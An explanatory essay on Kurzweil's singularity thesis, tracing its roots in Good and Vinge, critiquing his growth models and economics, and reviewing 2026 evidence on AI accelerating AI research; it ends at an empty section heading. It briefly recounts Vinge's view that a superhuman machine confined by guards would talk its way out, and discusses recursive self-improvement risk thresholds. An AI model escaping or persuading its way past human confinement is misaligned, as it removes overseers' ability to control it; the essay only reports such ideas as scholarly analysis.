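# Kurzweil's singularity thesis, transhumanism and the funding of AI

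## What the singularity and transhumanism mean, and where they came from

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who argues that technology accelerates according to a regular law, that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, and that people will merge with them by about 2045. He calls that merger the Singularity. He built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, and he explains in Edge's *The Singularity* that he began to study trends because most inventors fail through bad timing, with devices that work but that the market isn't ready for. His forecasts grew out of that study, and he set them out in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He works at Google, where PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* gives his title as "principal researcher and AI visionary".

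People used the word "singularity" before Kurzweil, mostly to mean something else. The singularity is a forecast, while transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of human bodies and minds. Many people hold both, but neither requires the other.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" goes back to one sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped lay the foundations of computing and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. There is nothing in the sentence about thinking machines, and no date. The word may not have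 been von Neumann's, since Ulam was paraphrasing. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. That meaning fits a loss of predictability better than it fits fast growth.

The idea that machines would surpass human intelligence had a separate origin. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague in codebreaking, explained how this could happen, most famously in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so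 an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Quotations of the passage often stop there, including the one in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Good's sentence continues with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, which was wrong, and that it would most likely run on vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a much better guess about where AI was heading.

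Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, joined the word to the mechanism. The Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) dates his first use of it to 1982, but the text that spread it was a talk he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium eleven years later. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" and described four ways of getting there:

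- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up, together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Every route except the biological one depends on better hardware, and Vinge based his date largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous few decades. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making this sort of promise for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He suspected that the routes through networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, would be easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Kurzweil's merger of people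 and machines is a form of intelligence amplification.

Vinge argued by analogy that the future would break with the past. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such trials faster still would open a similar gap between itself and us. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-level mind that runs faster, from a "strong" form that differs in kind, because a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. He was also much more pessimistic than Kurzweil. He thought human extinction was a real possibility and that confining such a machine was impractical, since a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would eventually talk its way out.

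### Three claims under one word

By the 2000s the word "singularity" had many senses, and Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine. One is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Most of the discussion concerns three senses, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated in an essay for MIRI (2007), the institute he had helped to found in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. He complained of writers who mash the three into "Singularity paste".

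Kurzweil uses "singularity" in the sense of *accelerating change*. Technology supplies the tools for making more technology, so its progress speeds up. The strong version of this claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict the dates of future advances. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), he defines the Singularity as a future period of change so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human life. In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, which The Kurzweil Library hosts, he writes that growth rates will stay finite and will only look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced themselves.

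Vinge's *event horizon* is the point after which our models of the future stop working, because something smarter than us is making the decisions. Good's *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop that Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction. It takes off if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

A standard growth equation discussed by Sandberg shows how much acceleration and explosion can differ. In the equation, dX/dt = gX^φ, X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps produce more. For illustration, X starts at 1 and g is 0.02 per year.

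| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years | growth continues, ever more slowly in percentage terms |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | X reaches infinity in year 50 |

Kurzweil claims a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is faster than the middle row but also stays finite at every date. In the bottom row, the runaway case, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Hardly anyone thinks a real quantity would do this, and Sandberg treats the blow-up as a sign that some other process takes over before then. He adds that extremely rapid growth would become likely if minds could be copied like software. That is a reason to take Good seriously, but neither this point nor Good's argument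 gives a value for φ. Good shows that a machine could design a better machine, but leaves open whether the next improvement would be easier or harder to find than the last.

Each of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. Tools might improve exponentially for a century without any machine ever out-thinking its designers, which would be acceleration alone. Vinge expected such a world to have a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Or progress might be slow and hardware stagnant until somebody finds a program that can improve itself. That would be an explosion without acceleration, and it need not be unpredictable either. Yudkowsky illustrates the horizon by pointing out that you cannot know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you play as well as it does. But you can still predict that it will win, and people who knew what a superhuman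 machine was trying to achieve might likewise foresee a fair amount. There could also be a horizon alone. If biologists slowly raised one generation's intelligence far above ours and then could go no further, there would be no runaway improvement, but we would have little idea what those people would do next.

The strong versions of these claims conflict. Yudkowsky points out that using today's hardware trend to predict what 2099 will be like, after smarter-than-human AI has arrived, contradicts the event horizon claim. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because progress driven by much faster minds would outpace the old trend.

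*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark all said during 2026 that the singularity had begun, and that the founders of the payments company Stripe dated it to January 1. Stripe's evidence is that incorporations through one of its products more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose 50% in a year. Clark means that science is moving faster than people can follow. These are reports of acceleration, though Clark's perhaps also involves the idea of a horizon. But Good's claim needs evidence of how much each generation of AI shortens the work of building the next. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates cases in which AI improves only its own software, chip technology as well, or chip production too. The software loop has the shortest delays, while the last has to wait for new factories.

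Two other terms describe stages on the way to the singularity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Kurzweil used a stricter standard on Science Friday, where he described a computer that can do basically anything a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and Good's ultraintelligent machine is a strict version of it. These writers disagree about several things, and one of the main ones is how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence, which Vinge thought would happen quickly.

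### Transhumanism

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, gave transhumanism its name in a 1957 essay. He wanted a word for the belief that humanity could deliberately transcend itself as a species, not just in a few individuals, and described this as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley, a prominent eugenicist, was thinking of education, better social conditions and heredity, and hardly at all of computers.

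The next step was to treat present-day humans as a stage in a longer development. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American writer who taught in New York, changed his name to FM-2030, after the year he hoped to turn 100. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) he described "transhumans" as transitional people, whose technology and way of life already pointed towards a later stage. He died in 2000, and a cryonics company froze his body in the hope that future medicine could revive him.

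The organised movement began in California. In 1988 Max More, a British philosopher, and Tom Bell, a lawyer writing as T. O. Morrow, launched the magazine *Extropy*. They made up the title as an opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. An Extropy Institute followed in the early 1990s, with a mailing list where people argued about life extension, nanotechnology, cryonics and AI, often from a strongly libertarian position. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the subject a more academic and less libertarian home. Its founding declaration called for research into the coming technologies and their dangers, defended people's moral right to use them on themselves, and expressed concern for all sentient beings, including animals and artificial minds. The association renamed itself Humanity+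 in 2008.

*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), a long written exchange, begins with the question of what they wanted. More answered that he had always been dissatisfied with the limits of people's wisdom, emotional development, senses and bodies. He gave up first on psychic phenomena and then on religion, and concluded that only "science and technology steered by human values" could change this. He wanted to overcome ageing and death first, then to gain greater intelligence and the power to reshape one's own character. He borrowed Nietzsche's image of man as a bridge and not a goal. These aims do not depend on a predicted date or on machines taking control of the future.

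### More's quarrel with Kurzweil

More's views don't necessarily represent the movement he helped found, but they are informative because he had every reason to welcome Kurzweil's conclusion and accepted only part of it. He rejected both an instantaneous singularity and the kind he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which AI quickly outpaces humans, who have no guaranteed place. He expected a "surge" that historians would call sudden but people would live through in stages, with much longer lives probably arriving before superintelligence. He thought it would come no earlier than 2020, probably no later than 2100, and most likely around the middle of the century.

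More's main objection was that people and organisations are slow to put new technology to use. Electricity and the telephone took decades to go from invention to widespread effects, and businesses had used computers for a generation before the gains appeared in productivity figures. He advised companies on change and had watched sound software fail because nobody reorganised the work around it. He thought Kurzweil's curves might describe the invention of new technologies very well and still mislead about their use. Kurzweil replied that adoption was speeding up along with everything else, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends.

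More had already partly conceded the point about adoption. But he also argued that slower technologies hold back faster ones, and Kurzweil's own figures somewhat support this. Kurzweil estimated that the price-performance of processors (the number of calculations a fixed sum buys) doubled about every year, and the productivity of software development about every six years. At those rates, hardware would improve a thousandfold in ten years and programming productivity roughly threefold.

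Kurzweil noted that his date of 2045 and More's best guess were perhaps five years apart. Kurzweil held that stopping technological progress was essentially impossible, whereas More thought the surge was highly likely but not certain, and that it depended on hard work and some luck. More worried about how believing in a guaranteed singularity affects people. He thought the belief too close to the Christian rapture, and he already knew of life-extension enthusiasts who neither exercised nor ate well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians". Kurzweil also disliked this attitude, but he wondered whether humanity's longing for salvation might exist in order to anticipate the Singularity, and More asked who, in that case, had given us that longing.

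They also disagreed about whether the period after the Singularity would still be human. Kurzweil objected to More's phrase "the remaining human future". He preferred to call the period "post biological" rather than "post human", because the new intelligence would derive from ours and could still count as human. On that point he was closer to Huxley than More was.

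## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gets his dates from a general claim about how technology develops, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) first argues that nearly all forecasters mistake exponential change for linear change. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so people expect the next fifty years to bring roughly as much change as the last fifty.

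The law covers what Kurzweil calls evolutionary processes, meaning biological evolution and the technology that grew out of it. These processes speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In a second feedback loop, people put more money and effort into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself increases. This produces the double exponential. Kurzweil traces the acceleration back to the origin of life: the first cells took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and early inventions such as the wheel tens of thousands.

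### From S-curves to six epochs

Exponential growth eventually stops, as it did for rabbits in Australia when they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil accepts this objection for any particular technology, which follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as the method reaches its limits. But he thinks a new method then takes over, and that the chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes this as a cascade in which each S-curve is steeper than the one before. Kurzweil acknowledges that growth has an ultimate limit, since matter and energy can support only a finite amount of computing, but he doesn't expect that limit to constrain growth this century.

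His best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The machines belong to five "paradigms":

- electromechanical calculators, such as those used for the 1890 US census;
- machines built from relays;
- vacuum-tube computers;
- computers built from separate transistors;
- integrated circuits, which pack many transistors onto one chip.

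Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the integrated circuit, the last of Kurzweil's five computing paradigms. He expected it to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's plot of computing price-performance curved upwards because the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote.

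Five paradigms give only four transitions, which is little evidence for a law. Kurzweil's 2005 book adds a much longer history, divided into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a universe saturated with intelligence. Only the last two are forecasts. Fisher and Severini explain that he treats the whole sequence as one process of increasing order that started with the Big Bang. It's hard to see how anyone could test this, because no common unit measures both the formation of the first molecules and the speed of a microchip. Critics who call his view religious usually have this cosmic version of the law in mind.

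### Twenty thousand years of progress

The most quoted claim in the 2001 essay is that progress in the twenty-first century will equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Kurzweil derives this figure by assuming that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. After ten decades, the rate is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the starting rate.

The total depends on which rate one uses within each decade. If every decade counts at the rate reached at its end, the first contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. This overstates the total if the rate rises continuously, in which case the total is the area under the curve 2^(t/10) from t = 0 to t = 100, or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil seems to have used end-of-decade rates throughout. He also says that a century's worth of progress will take only 25 calendar years, which is exactly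 what those rates give (20 + 40 + 40), whereas the continuous calculation gives about 30.

None of this matters much to his argument, since 14,800 years of progress would still be startling. His claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years is a bigger problem. Kurzweil measures that rate by how quickly one paradigm replaces another, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a paradigm. The essay has no independent measurement showing that the rate doubles every ten years rather than, say, every thirty. If it doubled every thirty, the century would bring roughly 390 years of progress.

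### The model and its algebra

For computing, Kurzweil offers a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. He makes two assumptions:

- V = C₁W (computing power is proportional to knowledge);
- dW/dt = C₂V (knowledge grows in proportion to computing power).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀·exp(C₁C₂t), where W₀ is the initial stock of knowledge. V grows the same way. This is an ordinary exponential, like Moore's law.

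Kurzweil then adds the second loop by letting spending on computing, N, grow exponentially as well. If N = exp(kt), knowledge grows according to dW/dt = C₂NV, which is C₁C₂·exp(kt)·W. The proportional growth rate is now C₁C₂·exp(kt), so the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and the solution is

W = W₀·exp[(C₁C₂/k)·(exp(kt) − 1)].

That is a true double exponential, but the solution Kurzweil prints has the form (a^(bt))^(ct), which equals a^(bct²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, instead of by the same percentage as in a double exponential. His assumptions do imply double exponential growth, but his algebra does not produce it.

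In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked with similar equations but got much more extreme results. He assumed that each advance multiplies computing power instead of adding to it, because a better circuit and a better chip design each improve the effect of the other. If people do the research at a steady pace, this gives an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do the research, computing power reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil also says that innovations multiply, and calls his own equation, V = C₁W, conservative for that reason, but he doesn't draw this conclusion. Moravec thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching a larger store of it may take more computation.

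Moravec's later, simpler version, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), studies dx/dt = x^p, which is Sandberg's growth equation with p in place of φ. He was surprised to find that x reaches infinity in a finite time whenever p exceeds 1, however slightly. If x starts out growing by 2% a year, it becomes infinite after 50 years when p is 2, 500 years when p is 1.1, and 5,000 years when p is 1.01. When p is 0.5, x eventually grows only in proportion to the square of time.

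If knowledge x grows at the rate dx/dt = x^p, then p = 1 gives a plain exponential, and any p above 1 gives a literal singularity, where x becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil's double exponential grows faster than the plain exponential but never becomes infinite, even though p only slightly above 1 is enough for a singularity. Moravec found that dx/dt = x·(1 + log x) produces a double exponential, and that squaring the term in brackets produces a singularity. Which of the three curves growth follows therefore depends on how much each bit of knowledge helps people or machines find the next, which the equations can't determine.

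### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil also fitted a formula to his data, and it makes a definite prediction:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

This formula is a true double exponential, and it gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023 and 10¹⁷ for 2026. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The formula reaches that figure late in 2023, which matches the date he gave for $1,000 buying a human brain's worth of computing.

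Comparisons depend heavily on what counts as a calculation. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counts the simple operations of a neural network, which he thought would cost at most a hundredth as much as a conventional computer's. This is reasonable, because modern AI runs largely on low-precision arithmetic. But comparisons then need a stated precision, since without one they can give almost any answer.

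Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, for example, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999. Nvidia rates it at about 105 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, and at 3,352 trillion in 4-bit arithmetic if the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. The table gives the price in year-2000 dollars, since Kurzweil used constant dollars, and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer.

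| Arithmetic | Operations per second per $1,000 | When Kurzweil's formula reaches this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2016 |
| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2020 |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2021 |

For the start of 2025 the formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶, so the card falls short by a factor of about 16 on the most generous count and about 500 on the strictest, which puts it between four and eight years behind. Being four years late after a quarter of a century is respectable, but a sixteenfold shortfall is large for a law that is supposed to be smooth. The gap is also widening, because the formula now has price-performance doubling every eleven months.

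In a 2022 study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, the research group Epoch AI found that performance per dollar, at a fixed precision, doubled about every two and a half years. At that pace it grows sixteenfold in a decade, while Kurzweil's formula gives growth of about 1,700-fold between 2016 and 2026. Chipmakers have made up part of the difference by moving to lower precision and designing circuits specially for neural networks. The RTX 5090 is 32 times faster in the most favourable 4-bit case than in 32-bit arithmetic. This helps AI, but it looks like another S-curve that is already far along, because a number takes up at least one bit and chipmakers therefore can't reduce precision many more times.

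The price data support the law's more modest claim, that computing gets exponentially cheaper. Prices kept falling exponentially after the old style of chip improvement began to falter, and much of the later improvement came from specialised parallel chips rather than the nanotubes Kurzweil had in mind. The claim that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking fits the data poorly, and it may not have been right about the twentieth century either. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Two straight lines that meet at such a break can look much like one smooth curve bending upwards.

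### Who chooses the milestones?

The evidence for acceleration outside computing is weaker. Kurzweil's 2005 book plots fifteen lists of milestones in the history of life and technology and shows the gaps between them shrinking towards the present. He drew on data collected by Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, but Modis rejected his conclusion. Modis thought the growth of complexity was following a single large S-curve and was already near the middle, so change would soon begin to slow. Kurzweil answered the charge that the milestones were chosen selectively by saying that the lists came from different people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and agreed with one another.

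The lists could agree because their compilers share a bias. People know more about recent events and think more of them worth listing. Suppose everyone picks three milestones from the last ten years, three from the hundred years before that, three from the thousand before that, and so on. The gaps between milestones will then shrink steadily towards the present, whatever happened in history. A scholar in 1500 with the same habit would have found all of history speeding up towards 1500. The chart therefore can't establish a precise rate of acceleration, or a date at which the gaps vanish, even though hardly anyone doubts that technology moved faster in 1900 than in 10,000 BC.

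Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams proposed a similar law in 1904, the "Law of Acceleration", based on how fast coal extraction was doubling. He later extended it to human thought, and expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Coal extraction did not keep doubling at that rate.

Other milestones can suggest that technological change is not accelerating. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compares his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. For his own lifetime, Nordmann, a philosopher born in 1956, could name mainly the information age and the contraceptive pill. He thinks the steep rise in productivity since 1750 reflects the spread of capitalism and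 a finer division of labour, which aren't the same as technological progress. His comparison is also selective, and readers of the article quickly supplied long lists of what he had left out.

Nordmann's better argument is that Moore's law came true partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums on meeting it. If so, the trend reflects the industry's goals and budgets as well as technology. Kurzweil had considered this explanation, which he attributes to an IBM scientist, but wanted a deeper cause. He could point out that computing had grown exponentially through four earlier paradigms, before the industry had such a plan. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will fund the next paradigm.

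### The missing growth

If technology were accelerating in general, one would expect to see it in the economy. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) recounts that Kurzweil expected this in a 2001 essay. He thought the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, and that the long-run rate would itself rise as a double exponential. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil left the key paragraph of this forecast out of later reprints of the essay.

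In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledges the puzzle and answers that GDP misses most of what information technology gives people. The computer he used as a student, which MIT bought in 1963, counted as about $3.1 million of economic activity, while a phone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful counts as a few hundred dollars. He also cites an estimate that Americans' time on Facebook was worth about $230 billion in a year when the company's American revenue was $8 billion.

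This argument has some merit, since free services do have value. But the Facebook estimate prices people's hours at the minimum wage, a method that would assign value even to time spent doing nothing. It also leaves out what people would otherwise have done with the time. FAI suggests a simpler explanation, which is that each further tenfold improvement in computing is worth less to its users than the last.

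In *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin asked what happens to spending on computation when computation gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much and total spending rises by about 40%. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spending falls by about 30%. In the first case, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and pulls overall growth towards its rapid pace. In the second, computing becomes nearly free and nearly irrelevant to growth, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Growth continues at the familiar 3% or so only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

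Quiggin thought in 2005 that the elasticity was only a bit above 1. He was unconvinced by Kurzweil, but he didn't rule out a burst of growth, because one had already happened in communications. Productivity there had grown by 4 or 5% a year for decades, and the rate jumped to about 70% around 1990, once communications could go digital. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), which reposts the review, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. That comparison seems too dismissive of recent AI, but his economic argument doesn't depend on it. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applies the argument to the companies now building data centres. The price of running AI models has fallen steeply, and although use is growing fast, it may not grow fast enough to bring in the revenue these companies need. Quiggin finds it slightly more plausible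 that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely untouched, in which case investors will lose most of what they put in, but he says nobody can tell for sure.

Other economists have reached similar conclusions. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Robin Hanson found that an economy could in principle grow as fast as computing power, but only if the technology behind the growth met strong conditions. He doubted that any single technology could meet them, although everything invented over a century and a half might. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus argued that growth can take off if information substitutes easily enough for ordinary labour, capital and materials. His tests on economic data suggested that such a takeoff was not near.

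All of these tests use past data, which limits what they can rule out. If a technology replaces only part of a worker's job, the rest remains a bottleneck, and growth figures may show very little until that part is replaced too. But this point also counts against Kurzweil. A sudden late jump in growth would not fit his law, which describes a gradual acceleration that anyone could see in advance by plotting the curve.

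### Software, and ideas that get harder to find

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, that faster computers don't think any better unless someone writes the software. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows efforts to understand the mind well enough to reproduce it. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) quotes the central passage, in which they argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Progress in understanding cognition would therefore slow down even as hardware got faster.

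In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil had already called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and he expected researchers to get the software mainly by scanning brains and copying their design. In his reply to Allen, he added that the genome limits how complicated the brain's basic design can be, since it compresses to only about 50 million bytes. He also argued that software improves quickly. On one benchmark problem in production planning, computers became 43 million times faster over fifteen years, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 43,000 and faster processors a factor of 1,000.

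One benchmark is thin evidence, but later measurements of AI support him here. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Chips improved much more slowly. The complexity brake also mattered less than Allen expected, because AI researchers didn't have to understand cognition. They trained large networks on large amounts of data, and the networks picked up abilities that nobody had explained in advance. Kurzweil's main proposed route, through detailed brain scans, contributed little to this, but he also mentioned the possibility of training large neural networks to read, which was closer to what happened.

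A related objection is that the smooth curve on Kurzweil's chart depended on rising research effort. Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling of transistor density had come to need more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Kurzweil might answer that the second loop in his theory is about growing resources. But in his model the growth rate rises in proportion to spending, and his own figures contradict that. He says that the money invested in high technology increased more than a thousandfold in 25 years, while the growth rate in his fitted formula rises by about 36% over the same period. Not all of that money went into making computers faster, but the mismatch is so large that the extra money must have bought much less progress than the model implies.

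Walsh, an AI researcher, adds several reasons to doubt that self-improving machines would escape this. In 2016 he expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that their intelligence would run away. If each generation of a system improves by half as much as the one before, it can improve forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Exponential growth in computing can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows even faster. Being good at a task is also different from being good at getting better at it. People find it much easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn, and Walsh noted that the deep-learning systems of the time could recognise speech without contributing anything to deep learning.

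The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks the intelligence of computers grew by the same factor.

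That last comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because it depends on the scale. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, wherever the player starts. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Walsh himself points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has a natural unit for intelligence, so it's probably better to ask what the machines can do, particularly whether they can do AI research.

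### AI that speeds up AI research

Kurzweil's deeper reply to the claim that ideas get harder to find is that the supply of researchers will grow. In the 2001 essay he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom a year would be like a millennium.

Suppose that with a fixed number of human researchers, knowledge (x) grows as dx/dt = x^φ, with φ below 1, so that progress keeps slowing in percentage terms. If machines then do the research, their number and skill grow in proportion to x, and twice the research effort produces twice the results, the equation becomes dx/dt = x^(φ+1). The exponent is then above 1 whenever φ is above zero. Percentage growth can therefore keep rising even as ideas get harder to find, provided that machines multiply the researchers fast enough. But twice the effort may well produce less than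 twice the results, especially if the researchers all have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

There is now some evidence on this from inside the AI developer Anthropic, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

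The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. Many of the tasks have clear right answers, which suits AI better than much real work does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't check the strongest evidence.

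The unreleased models affect the shape of the curve as well as its speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), notes that a single sudden jump in otherwise unchanged progress could explain the public models alone. He thinks that explanation no longer works once the unreleased models are included. He had expected roughly this result, but other informed people hadn't, including one researcher he mentions who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

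A second estimate is based on code output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, a strong assumption when a machine writes the code at almost no cost, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Output per researcher also isn't the same as the speed of progress, since researchers need computing power too.

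These findings support the first part of Kurzweil's theory, in which the tools from one stage speed up work on the next. They also weaken Walsh's argument about learning to learn, which was a fair description of 2016. They fit the rest of the law less well. Kurzweil claimed that the overall rate of progress doubled every decade, along a curve that people could do little to disturb. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so this doubling took a year or two, in one field and at one company. If it's real and continues, it looks more like the start of Good's intelligence explosion than part of a smooth historical curve. It could also be a single gain that leaves AI improving at a faster but constant rate.

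Which of these it is depends largely on bottlenecks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. In the main assessment, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out.

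## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have fared

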